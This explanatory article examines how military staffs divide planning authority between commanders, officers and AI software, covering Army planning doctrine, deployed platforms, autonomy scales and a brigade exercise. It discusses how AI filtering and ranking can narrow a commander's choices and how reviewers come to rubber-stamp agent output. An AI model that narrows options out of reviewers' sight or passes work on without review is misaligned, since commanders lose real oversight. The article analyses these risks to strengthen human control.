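# Human and AI Authority in Military Planning: What AI May Lead, What It May Support and What Stays Human-Only

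## How does a military staff plan an operation, and where does AI now enter?

Military planning turns a task from a higher headquarters into an order that subordinate units can carry out. A commander directs the work and is responsible for the result. Most of the work is done by a staff of officers and enlisted specialists, organised into sections for intelligence, operations, logistics and other fields. Armed forces now give some of this work to AI software, which reads incoming orders, summarises intelligence, drafts plans and proposes ways to accomplish a mission. They must therefore decide which planning tasks the software may do under review, which it may only assist with, and which judgements a person has to make.

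Staffs exist because no commander can absorb everything relevant to a decision, from changing intelligence to fuel supplies. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes the staff as a way of distributing that mental load, with each section handling part of the information and giving its judgements to the commander. Much of the work is reading, reconciling and rewriting documents, tasks that current AI does most readily.

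### The seven steps

The US Army plans operations using the military decision-making process, an iterative method for understanding the situation and mission, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order. This is the official definition from Army Doctrine Publication (ADP) 5-0, *The Operations Process*, as reproduced in The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-making Process (MDMP)*, a commercial digest of doctrine. ADP 5-0 sets out the principles, and Field Manual (FM) 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*, gives the detailed procedure. The July 2019 edition of ADP 5-0 was still current in March 2026, according to the *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft from the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF). The Army introduced FM 5-0 as a dedicated planning manual in 2022 and reissued it in 2024.

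The cover of the U.S. Army's 1997 manual *Staff Organization and Operations*, since replaced by later manuals, already listed the seven steps by the same names. For example, a division might order a brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, to seize a bridge.

1. Receipt of mission. The staff gathers maps, the division's plan and its own latest assessments. The commander gives initial guidance and divides the available time between the brigade's planning and that of its battalions, which receive a warning order so that they can begin to prepare.
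2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the order requires, including tasks that it only implies, such as clearing mines from the approach road. Intelligence preparation, the analysis of terrain, weather, civilians and enemy, yields a judgement of what the enemy may do. The step produces a restated mission, the commander's planning guidance and the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the result wanted.
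3. Course of action development. A course of action is one possible way of carrying out the mission, specific enough for the staff to compare it with others. One might rush the bridge from the front while another crosses at a ford upstream and takes the defenders from behind. Each has to be feasible, suitable to the mission, acceptable in cost and risk, complete, and different enough from the rest to be a real alternative. The staff produces a sketch and a written statement of each.
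4. Course of action analysis. The staff war-games each option, move by move, against what the enemy might do. Weak options get repairs or drop out. The survivors acquire a timetable that fits the units' actions together and a list of the moments at which the commander will have to decide something.
5. Course of action comparison. Staff officers score the options against criteria fixed beforehand, such as speed or expected losses, often in a weighted table. The product is a recommendation.
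6. Course of action approval. The commander picks an option, alters it, or sends the staff back to start again. With the choice comes a decision about which risks the brigade will run.
7. Orders production. The staff turns the chosen option into a full order with annexes on intelligence, fires, supply and communications. The commander approves it, and the battalions plan from it in turn.

Errors in the early steps carry through to much later ones. Park, Shim and Kim, researchers in South Korea's defence ministry, a university and the state defence laboratory, stress in their design study *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) that a plan depends heavily on the enemy actions it anticipates. If intelligence preparation is careless, the manoeuvre plan based on it may fail even if the later steps are done well. An AI summary at step two can therefore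 influence the decision at step six, even if nobody asked the software for a decision.

The process is also slow, taking a brigade or larger formation at least eight to twelve hours according to the USAREUR-AF draft. *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación*, an article on AI in the seven steps reposted by an Argentine military faculty, makes the usual case for automation, which is that the steps often take more time than a staff has, so the staff examines fewer enemy and friendly options than it should.

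Headquarters that combine several US services follow the joint planning process in Joint Publication 5-0. It has the same seven-part structure as the Army's process under slightly different names, opening with "planning initiation" and closing with "plan or order development". NATO's equivalent publication is AJP-5, and its senior headquarters work from the Comprehensive Operations Planning Directive. According to the handbook of CIMIC-COE, NATO's centre of excellence for civil-military cooperation, land headquarters commanding several corps and above use the directive, while units up to corps level use APP-28, a tactical guide with three phases and seven steps. The directive covers a longer period than the Army's process. It begins with monitoring a possible crisis, before any mission exists, and continues through execution to the final handover. Staff analyse the mission, develop courses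 of action and write the plan in its middle phases.

### Who does what

Army doctrine divides planning between the commander and the staff. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, summarises the division in ADP 5-0 as commander driven and staff supported. The commander frames the problem, defines the end state, develops the broad approach, selects the decisive operation and accepts risk. The staff maintains estimates, synchronises the parts of the plan, compares options and turns guidance into orders. The article argues that AI belongs on the staff's side of this division, but that is an inference from doctrine. ADP 5-0 predates the use of language models in headquarters, and it divides the work between people, all of whom can be questioned, relieved or disciplined.

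The staff's basic product is the running estimate, a section's continuously updated assessment of its own field. Under the ADP 5-0 definition, quoted in Small Wars Journal (2025), the estimate shows whether the current operation is going according to the commander's intent and whether planned future operations are supportable. For the brigade at the bridge, the logistics section would track working trucks, fuel and ammunition, and would have to warn that using the upstream ford would take more fuel than the brigade has. The Army warns in FM 6-0, cited in the same article, that neglected estimates can lead to flawed plans or bad decisions. Richards and Arrington treat the estimate as the starting point for considering AI because large staffs spend considerable time updating it.

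Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, which a staff can do. Risk acceptance is an authorised person's decision to go ahead despite an assessed risk and to answer for it. The U.S. Army's *The Operations Process* (2022), a chapter of the field manual on operations, makes commanders responsible for ensuring that authority to accept risk sits at the appropriate level of command. For instance, a division commander may let a brigade commander accept the risk of some losses and keep the graver decisions. The same passage makes staffs responsible for supplying relevant information and anticipating needs.

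In practice the line is less clear than it is in doctrine. By the time a commander chooses between two ways of taking a bridge, the staff has discarded several others, set the criteria and written the descriptions. Well before language models arrived, some officers and scholars thought the staff's influence had gone too far. Vego (2018), in *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process*, contrasts the staff-heavy process with the older "commander's estimate of the situation", which put the commander at the centre even in its name, and holds that the commander alone should be responsible for the decision. If a human staff can limit a commander's judgement in this way, so can software that drafts faster than any staff.

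### What the software does for a staff

A decision-support system is software that organises information or evaluates options for a person who then decides. Such systems have existed for decades. Park and colleagues describe rule-based systems, which apply written doctrine and expert knowledge and are fairly easy to inspect, and end-to-end learning systems, which go straight from raw data to an output and are much harder to explain. Explanation matters to a staff because officers must be able to justify the options they recommend.

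A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it is given. Given a hundred-page division order, it can list one brigade's tasks, draft a mission statement in the Army's format or condense a logistics annex to half a page for the commander. The text it produces can read well even when the calculations behind it are wrong. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, examined a planning tool called Donovan and found it weak in computational and geographic reasoning, both of which a movement plan needs. Their finding concerns one product in 2025, and newer models are considerably stronger.

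An AI agent is software, now usually built on a language model, that carries out a multi-step task for a user and can access other programs. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) gives a scheduled search as an everyday example. In a headquarters, an agent could check the fuel database every hour, recalculate the logistics estimate and alert the section when the upstream crossing is no longer supportable. Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent can start work without being asked, so it also influences what the staff pays attention to and when. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports an experiment in which staff-college students used agents built for particular planning products to generate running estimates and intelligence preparation for the second step.

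These categories overlap in real products. A headquarters may well use one platform that displays a map, lets officers ask a language model about it and runs agents in the background.

### What is in use in late 2026

The best-known such platform is Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to apply AI to drone video, and Palantir is its main software integrator. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map-based interface that merges many data feeds; the US command for the Middle East was drawing on 179 sources in 2024. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026), told Congress in May in *Written Statement for the Record* that the system had over 50,000 users. Most of the publicity has been about targeting, but Palantir also lists "AI-enabled deliberate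 planning and execution" among the baseline capabilities. There is less public evidence of what that means for a planner. CSIS relies on a 2023 Palantir demonstration of functions that were then still planned, and on a former Maven technology chief, who said that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action.

A system's underlying AI model can change while its interface stays the same. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude supplied the American system's language functions until a dispute over permitted uses led the Pentagon to order its vendors to remove Claude from their defence products. A staff that has learned where one model tends to go wrong may have to learn the weaknesses of its replacement.

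*NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that NATO's operational headquarters committed to its own version of Maven in April 2025, expressly for military planning. NATO's military headquarters announced on 30 June 2026 that the system had reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). The text was republished in August as *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2026). According to that text, the platform connects command and control systems across NATO and can work with any AI model, including those of France's Mistral AI and America's Meta. It is accredited for NATO's classified network, which its programme director called authorisation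 to use it "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities".

That is broad permission to operate, and the announcement contains no rule on which outputs an officer must check or which planning steps remain with people. Its one example of automation is from the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, where the system automated the scripting of events and the opposing force's responses. Writing the enemy's part in an exercise is close to what a staff does when it war-games a course of action, though a mistake in an exercise does much less harm.

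GenAI.mil is a more general tool. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) opened it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government and promised further models for military personnel, civilians and contractors, according to CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). (The Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since 2025.) ChatGPT Mil followed in August 2026, and Richards and Arrington expect it to be used in document-heavy planning and logistics work. Stanley testified that by May the platform had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 agents, and that more than 30,000 people had received its training. That is roughly one trained person for every forty users, though units may also train people in other ways. Stanley did not say how many of the agents do planning work. The uses he mentioned include real-time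 guidance on the law of armed conflict, which a planning staff would ordinarily get from a military lawyer.

Agent Network comes closest to the commander's own decisions. The Pentagon announced it on 25 June 2026 as the second of seven "pace-setting projects" in its AI strategy, with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe as partners. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". In it, Stanley says human judgement stays at the centre of every targeting decision. The department also promises testing, operational evaluation and oversight.

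The firmest of these assurances concern targets, but the project also covers planning. The CDAO project list describes battle management and decision support starting from campaign planning, and MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, reports that human-supervised agents will support operational planning. The general promise that commanders make every decision applies to planning, but it does not specify who checks the options before a commander sees them, or who would notice a good option that the agents never offered. Defense One reported continuing concerns about the governance of such agents when the network was announced.

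The commands are building similar tools. Stanley described a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool for the Pacific, which he called an "AI-native decision layer for sustainment and risk", and an "agentic warfighting" project with the European command. A tool that handles both supply and risk might just assess the risk, or it might present a recommendation so complete that the user can accept the risk with one click.

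Current software can produce a draft at each of the seven steps. It can extract the tasks from the division's order, update the estimates, sketch the two ways to the bridge, play the enemy, fill in the comparison table and write the annexes. It can also draft the commander's intent and the paragraph in which the commander accepts the risk. Richards and Arrington would let AI shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and leave largely intact the part that coordinates the information and answers for it. But before software wrote drafts, the officer who produced an estimate usually answered for it too, and knew its weak points from having made it. When software writes the draft, does authority over each step belong to the person who set the software to work, the officer who checked the result, or the commander who signed it?

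## How are levels of AI authority over planning tasks defined?

Engineers had to divide authority between people and computers decades before military staffs did. In the 1970s the problem was the robot arm on an undersea vehicle. An operator at the surface guided the arm through murky water, often with a delayed signal, and a computer could take over some of the movements. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators controlled such machines at different degrees of automation. Most later scales descend from their ten levels, which now usually circulate in a version from 2000:

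1. The computer gives no help. The person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of alternatives.
3. The computer cuts the alternatives down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
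8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
10. The computer selects and acts without regard to the person.

Control passes from the person to the computer between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person agrees, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time, so a distracted operator's silence counts as agreement. The higher levels differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards.

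This scale suits machines that move things, but a planning staff mostly produces documents and judgements. Software that proposes courses of action falls between levels 2 and 4, regardless of the quality of its proposals. An agent that recalculates the fuel estimate every hour and posts the new figure is at level 7, although few commanders would think of that task as autonomous.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single scale of automation with four, one each for gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying out an action. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The authors also warned that automation changes what people do, and can add coordination work as well as take work away.

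The brigade from the previous section, which has orders to seize a bridge, could automate each planning function to a different level. Its software might collect reports around the clock and discard those it scores as unreliable without telling anyone, which is close to full automation of gathering. The same software might offer the commander three courses of action, which is only level 3 for the decision, and have no part in issuing the order. The discarded reports would limit what the commander can know, though nobody on the staff chose to discard them. If the headquarters described only how it uses the software for the decision and the order, it would seem more cautious than it is.

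In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, an article for NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, Scherrenburg (2025) raises this problem for the broad picture of the operating environment that NATO staffs build before they plan. Filtering data can exclude something vital, and Scherrenburg asks who selects the data, a software tool or people with their own viewpoints and search queries.

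The four ladders still don't fit planning perfectly, because they place the decision after the analysis. A staff makes dozens of small decisions during its analysis, such as which roads are passable and which enemy options to war-game. Assigning a single level of AI authority to "analysis" would miss these decisions, so a headquarters has to assign levels to particular tasks and products.

### What "in the loop" leaves out

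Public debate mostly uses broader terms. A human is "in the loop" if the system waits for approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if the system acts while a human watches and can intervene. These phrases became familiar through the debate over autonomous weapons, where the process ends in one identifiable act, such as firing a missile.

A plan has no such single moment. Suppose the brigade's software generates forty versions of the attack, scores them and shows the commander the best three. All three assault the bridge head-on, because week-old terrain data marks the upstream ford as impassable. The commander questions the staff closely, picks one, changes its timing and signs. The commander was the human in the loop throughout, but never had the chance to consider the ford.

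Annett and Giordano describe the mechanism in general terms in *Losing the Loop* (2026), a two-part commentary from the US National Defense University. As AI ranks and filters more of the information, the human keeps the formal authority to decide, but what the system presents has already partly determined the decision. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they apply the argument to weapons, arguing that an AI system's request for a person to approve a particular strike comes far too late in the process.

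Wood, a philosopher of military technology, and several co-authors raise a similar concern about software design in *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). They explain that decision-support systems can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, and that framing effects may then undermine the user's judgement. A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by how the options are described, when the options themselves are the same. Psychologists have documented such effects since the early 1980s, but the military evidence is thinner. Annett and Giordano state that early AI tools in surveillance and reconnaissance have already narrowed the choices people perceive, but they name no deployment and give no measurements.

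Human staffs discard options too, but a commander who wonders about the ford can ask the officer who ruled it out, and that officer can usually give a reason. Software can give one only if its designers made it keep the rejected options and the data behind each rejection. Describing the commander as "in the loop" doesn't specify whether the software keeps these records.

"On the loop" is even less informative. An officer watching a weapon system can see it begin to engage a target and can stop it, but when twenty agents are updating estimates, the officer sees many small changes and no obvious moment to step in.

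### Scales that grade the software, and scales that grade the relationship

Many scales of AI autonomy describe what the software does. In 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank focused on technological competition with China, proposed three levels for military generative AI, which its analysts explained in *Beyond ChatGPT*, published by Breaking Defense. At the first level, "content generation", the software does work such as summarising secret intelligence reports. At the second, "automated orchestration", it finds and calls up the right databases and tools from the hundreds in an operations centre. At the third, "agentic AI", it may carry out tasks under strict controls, such as organising a supply convoy.

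These levels are more useful for deciding what to buy, and in what order, than for deciding who is in charge. A language model that writes a complete operation order is at the lowest of the three levels, generating content, even though the order may commit thousands of soldiers. The analysts insisted that a knowledgeable human must always check an AI-written plan, but this requirement is not part of the levels and applies equally to all of them. The boundaries between the levels also vary. SCSP's *Department of Defense Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes an orchestration platform that could also complete tasks "semi-autonomously or autonomously", which in the interviews belonged to the agentic level.

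Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence in the defence context* takes an Australian approach that maps AI against the levels of war, from individual weapons to grand strategy, and against the progression from data through information and knowledge to wisdom. This can help a ministry see where AI is most productive and where it still needs human judgement. It does not specify whether a brigade's intelligence officer must read the software's assessment before the planners use it.

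An interaction-based level, by contrast, is a grade of AI authority set by who starts the work, who drafts, who decides and who can stop it, whatever the software's technical ability. The fullest recent example comes from outside the military. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers mean it to operate without user involvement. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. To show this, they keep the model, its tools, its computer and the request the same, and change only the part that the user plays:

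- As an operator, the user plans and directs the work. The agent helps on request, and may make suggestions that it carries out only after the user agrees.
- As a collaborator, the user shares planning and execution with the agent, can edit what it has done, and can take over any part of its work.
- As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. The user can pause the work or ask for changes, but may have no way to edit the output directly or take control.
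- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action.
- As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

These levels appeal to a headquarters because a commander can set them by order. An officer can direct every step of a very capable model's work, while a simple program can run unattended on a narrow job. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which in practice depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. The distinction matters to a staff because an agent that is allowed to send messages to subordinate units can do more harm than one that can only write in a draft folder, even when an officer supervises both equally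 closely.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to sort an organisation's own AI agents by risk, with stricter controls at the higher levels. A military version would have to specify that the user is a human, because the "user" in this scheme is whoever issues the request, and that can be another AI agent. A planning agent that approves an intelligence agent's work would meet the definition of an approver with no person involved.

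Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by running it on a set of tasks without help, then adding user involvement step by step until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This test is also open to objection, because the help an agent needs depends heavily on its ability. An agent that passes alone would count as fully autonomous even if its owners always make it ask permission. It makes more sense for a headquarters to record the permission it has granted and to treat the test as evidence about whether that permission is wise.

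Their idea of an "autonomy certificate" is closer to what an armed force would want. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a stated model, set of tools and working environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate. Under that rule, replacing the language model in a planning platform, as American vendors had to do with Claude, would mean reassessing how much authority the platform should have.

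Even the names of the roles can mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one in which AI acts "as a consultant", taking a substantive part only when a human calls on it. In the five-role scheme, the consultant is the human and the agent leads. An order authorising a planning tool "at consultant level" could therefore mean that the AI leads or that it contributes substantively only when asked. Another scale in the compendium defines its lower levels by how many tasks a system can automate, but its top level by the absence of oversight or control.

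### A five-level military table

Annett and Giordano offer the most developed military scale of this kind in the second part of their commentary, published in April 2026. The scale pairs each level of autonomy with a human role, a risk and the form of engagement they think the level requires.

| Level | What the system does | Human role | Operational risk | Engagement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
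| 1. Assistive | Combines data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decides directly | Overconfidence in data-driven outputs | Interpret and validate the outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Prioritises options, models outcomes, shapes courses of action | Has primary authority, with structured reliance on AI | Narrower choices and early bias | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Executes limited tasks and adjusts them within set bounds | Oversees and can intervene | Passive monitoring, with machine-driven action becoming normal | Fixed points for intervention and enforced reviews |
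| 4. Conditional | Selects and executes independently within defined missions | Has authority earlier, in design and authorisation | Responsibility spread across the system's life | Built-in ethical constraints and clear accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Directs its own actions across complex environments | Strategic oversight, away from the moment of action | Gaps in attribution, escalation, unclear command | Institutional control, validation before deployment, limits in doctrine |

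The columns on risk and engagement are the most valuable part for a staff because they show what officers should do at each level. For example, an officer whose tool shapes courses of action should question its assumptions, since checking its facts alone would not reveal an option that the tool left out. According to the paper, risk rises when human engagement weakens, which can happen at any level, and not merely because autonomy increases.

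The table is uneven as a scale for planning, though. Levels 3 to 5 describe systems that execute tasks, while nearly everything that planning software does falls into the first two levels. "Course-of-action shaping" at level 2 could cover both a tool that criticises an officer's sketch and one that writes the entire plan, even though these give AI very different amounts of authority.

The table also relies on a loose definition of meaningful human involvement, which covers the ability to understand, challenge or override outputs "at the point of decision or through upstream design authority". An engineer who set the software's scoring rules a year earlier could therefore count as the human involved in a brigade's plan. At the highest levels of autonomy, that engineer may be the only person who qualifies. In planning, an officer usually has time to review the output, and a rule can require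 that review.

### Three tiers and five questions

Three tiers are enough for planning tasks. A task is AI-led if AI starts or produces the work and a named human reviews it and is accountable for it. It is AI-supported if humans produce the work and use AI for information, drafts or criticism. It is human-only if a human must make the judgement, and the rule must then also state whether AI may inform that judgement.

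The operator and collaborator roles fall under AI-supported work, and the consultant and approver roles fall under AI-led work. The observer role fits none of the three tiers, because nobody reviews the output before others act on it. Releasing a plan unless someone vetoes it within ten minutes does not qualify as AI-led either, because the plan can go out without review.

Officers use AI drafts in both AI-led and AI-supported work. A practical test for telling the two apart is whose version stands if the officer changes nothing. If a logistics officer writes an estimate and borrows two paragraphs from a model, the work is AI-supported. If the model produces the complete estimate and the officer checks it for mistakes, the work is AI-led, even if the officer's name is at the top, because the model's version stands wherever the officer notices nothing wrong.

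A tier is still only a label until someone has answered five questions about the particular task. The usual answers look like this:

| Question | AI-led | AI-supported | Human-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work? | The software, on a trigger that a person has set, or a staff officer | A staff officer | The person with authority over the judgement |
| Who drafts? | The software | A staff officer, who may use AI material | The same person, or human staff |
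| Who decides? | The validator, who accepts, amends or rejects the draft | The responsible staff officer | The same person, who cannot pass the decision to software |
| What if nobody responds? | The draft goes no further | The work stays unfinished | Dependent work waits, or a named deputy decides |
| Who can reverse the result? | The validator or the commander | The responsible officer or the commander | The same person or a superior |

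The validator is the named person who must check a given kind of AI output before anyone uses it. Naming a post, such as the brigade's logistics officer, is better than writing that "a human" will review the output, because in a busy headquarters each officer may assume that another has reviewed it.

The most trouble arises when an approver doesn't respond and the rule doesn't cover what happens next. Planning runs to a deadline, so once the software has finished a draft, staff are under steady pressure to let it through. A rule that "the commander approves all plans" leaves open what happens when the commander is asleep and the battalions are waiting. The rule could name a deputy or hold the draft back. It could also let the draft go forward marked as unreviewed, but then the headquarters has knowingly allowed people to rely on a plan nobody has checked.

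The hourly fuel estimate raises the same difficulty on a small scale. No logistics officer will examine twenty-four updates a day. The officer might review the estimate at each change of shift and whenever it crosses a set limit, and the software's figure would remain in effect between reviews. That may be sensible for fuel, but it gives the software authority for several hours at a time, and the rule should record that.

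An AI-written product becomes harder to reverse once units act on it, even if the software still offers an "undo" button. Once a brigade has sent a warning order based on an AI-written mission analysis, its battalions begin to move fuel and brief their companies. If the brigade withdraws the analysis an hour later, the battalions will have lost an hour of preparation time. A good specification therefore states who can reverse a product and the last moment at which they can do so with little disruption, which is usually just before it leaves the headquarters.

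### Two readings of "human-only"

Officials and officers often promise that a certain judgement will stay with humans. This can mean that AI may contribute nothing to the judgement (the strict reading), or that a human must make it but may use AI to inform it (the weak reading). Suppose the brigade commander must decide whether to risk sending a battalion across the ford at night. Under the strict reading, the commander relies on the staff, the map and experience. Under the weak reading, the commander might also have an AI estimate of likely losses, a list of similar crossings, or a recommendation with a paragraph of reasons ready to sign.

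The main argument for strictly excluding AI is that it keeps the commander's judgement independent. A commander who has seen a recommendation can no longer find out what they would have thought without it, and the reasons they give afterwards may have come from the software. Excluding AI also makes responsibility easy to trace. But the commander may then miss something true and important. If a model has detected that the river rises quickly after rain in the hills, withholding this from the commander could lead to deaths and would do little for human judgement.

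A strict rule is also hard to apply, because AI work from earlier steps may already have shaped what reaches the commander. The rule therefore has to state which AI work it bars. It could bar AI from every product behind the decision, which would mean running much of the headquarters by hand, or bar only AI output about the judgement itself, such as a recommendation to accept the risk.

The weak reading of "human-only", which allows some AI input, also needs limits, or it becomes indistinguishable from AI-supported work. That input could range from a river depth to the answer itself, with the person only signing it. For "human-only" to mean anything under this reading, the person has to form the judgement and the reasons for it, while AI supplies facts or objections. A headquarters could also require the commander to write down a provisional view before opening the software's analysis.

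### One task in all five roles

In the second step of the Army's process, the brigade's intelligence officer must judge what the enemy will do. The enemy might hold the far bank, blow up the bridge and withdraw, or send a reserve across the ford to counterattack. In the following illustration, the software, the reports and the request stay the same, and only the officer's role changes.

As operator, the officer runs the whole assessment. The officer studies the ground first, works out which roads an enemy reserve could use, and then turns to the reports. The software summarises forty of them at the officer's request. It may suggest a search for sightings of demolition teams, but runs it only once the officer agrees. The officer lists the enemy's options, weighs them and writes that the enemy will probably hold the far bank. The software influences the assessment mainly through its summaries,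 so the officer's main check is to read some of the original reports and see what the summaries left out.

When the officer works as a collaborator, the software first drafts a plan and the officer rewrites it. The software then plots vehicle sightings and calculates how fast a reserve could reach the bridge, while the officer forms the hypotheses. Both write in the same document, and when the officer sees that the software has counted a convoy twice, the officer corrects the plot or takes over the task. The prediction is still the officer's, but after two hours it may be hard to tell where each supporting sentence came from unless the document keeps a record.

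In the consultant role, the software leads. It plans the assessment, analyzes the reports, and prompts the officer for information, such as how this enemy commander has used reserves before and whether a prisoner's account deserves much weight. The officer answers, objects that the software has neglected the possibility of withdrawal, and has it redo that part. The officer can halt the work but may be unable to edit the text. The assessment draws on the officer's knowledge only when the software requests it or the officer interrupts, so the ford may be left out if neither brings it up.

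An approver does most of the thinking before the work begins, by listing what will need permission. The list might include sending a drone over the ford and releasing the finished assessment to the planners. The software does the rest alone and delivers a complete, well-written prediction that the enemy will hold the far bank with a reserve to the north. To check it properly, the officer would have to open the reports behind it and find out which enemy options the software dropped, and why. Because that might take an hour and accepting takes a second, the officer may approve the prediction without checking it. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of the role. Another is whether an agent can reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential, since an action such as marking a ford as impassable may not look consequential.

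As observer, the officer watches the software continuously revise its prediction and pass each version directly to the tools that score courses of action. New reports shift the prediction from defence to withdrawal, and the frontal attack rises to the top of the comparison table. The officer can read about the change in the log but can intervene only by switching the software off, which would leave the planners with no assessment.

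If the brigade had declared the prediction human-only, the strict reading would rule out all five roles. The weak reading would allow the operator role as long as the officer did not ask the software for the prediction itself.

All five arrangements can produce the same assessment, for example that the enemy will probably hold the far bank. A commander reading it cannot tell whether an officer spent three hours reasoning towards it or accepted it with a click. The assessment therefore has to include a line stating who drafted it, who reviewed it and what the reviewer checked. Without that line, a commander may give a hurried approval the same weight as an expert's own judgement. Omitting it would also encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, because a human name on the document makes the output look independently confirmed.

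### Official scales

No armed force is known to have an official scale of AI authority over planning tasks, though one may exist in British, NATO or US Army doctrine, which is large and partly restricted. The best-known American rule on human control, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, covers autonomy in weapon systems and does not set levels of AI authority for staff work.

The US Air Force has come nearest to defining these levels. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the service's Transformational Model for Decision Advantage maps more than 50 decision points in command and control. For each, the model is meant to establish what humans should do, what machines should do and where automation fits. The Air Force uses it in experiments that test industry software alongside human crews. Planning needs this task-by-task approach, but the model is a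 map for command and control experiments and has no published set of grades that a planning staff could apply.

*A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) goes further into the planning process, defining roles for commanders, staffs and AI at every stage of military decision-making. The article appeared in an academic journal, and both parts of *Losing the Loop* carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. Commanders may borrow from any of this work, but none of it binds their staffs. For now, a brigade that wants a rule on who may accept an AI-written prediction of the enemy's actions has to write one into its own standing procedures.

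## Which planning tasks can AI lead?

A brigade writing its own rule on AI has to go through its planning tasks one by one. Drawing on staff work in the White House and the Pentagon, Canter (2026) argues in *Automating the Action Officer* that staffs must decide where to automate. Too little automation leaves old procedures in place, while too much weakens a staff's critical thinking and breaks the chain of human accountability.

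AI-led work suits tasks that pass three tests:

1. A reviewer can check the output against a source that the software did not write, such as the division's order or a fuel return.
2. The headquarters can undo an error before it does harm.
3. Checking the output costs less than doing the work.

The third test matters because of the Army's own advice. In *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*, written for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, Pharathikoune (2025) says a subject expert should always validate what two Army chatbots produce. If validating an estimate takes as long as writing one, the software saves no time, and the staff are likely to stop validating as soon as they get busy.

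### The exercise at Fort Polk

The fullest public account of a headquarters working this way comes from the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. It took AI tools to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where Army brigades fight a resident opposing force in a large simulated battle. Three captains on the brigade staff described the exercise for the Modern War Institute. Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, also described it to reporters. Breaking Defense published his account in *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), which dates the exercise to April.

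The staff used AI in five ways. When the division's order arrived, one tool extracted its tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines, and the brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour (Bell put it at under half an hour). A second tool used the same documents to produce a structured draft of the mission analysis, so the operations officer brought that draft to the briefing instead of marked-up notes.

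The captains considered the third use the most important. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added detail. Software transcribed the conversation, and thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft of the brigade order in the Army's format.

Once the staff had settled the scheme, AI also drafted warning orders, timelines and synchronisation tables, and did much of the rewriting after each change of plan. The brigade's executive officer used an AI tool to write awkward questions, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through thirty minutes early, and brought them to a staff meeting. The staff did not let AI write courses of action.

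The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. By Army practice, a headquarters uses no more than a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinates, so a 23-hour order meets the rule if the operation is about three days away. According to Bell, the battalions finished their defensive preparations 72 hours early, built every planned obstacle, rehearsed, and then added more. The defence held through three simulated chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots.

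It is hard to know how much of this is due to AI. The captains believe most brigades plan more slowly under such pressure, but they give no figures for other brigades, and nobody ran the same exercise without the tools. The staff had spent a year building AI into its routines and may also have been unusually well drilled.

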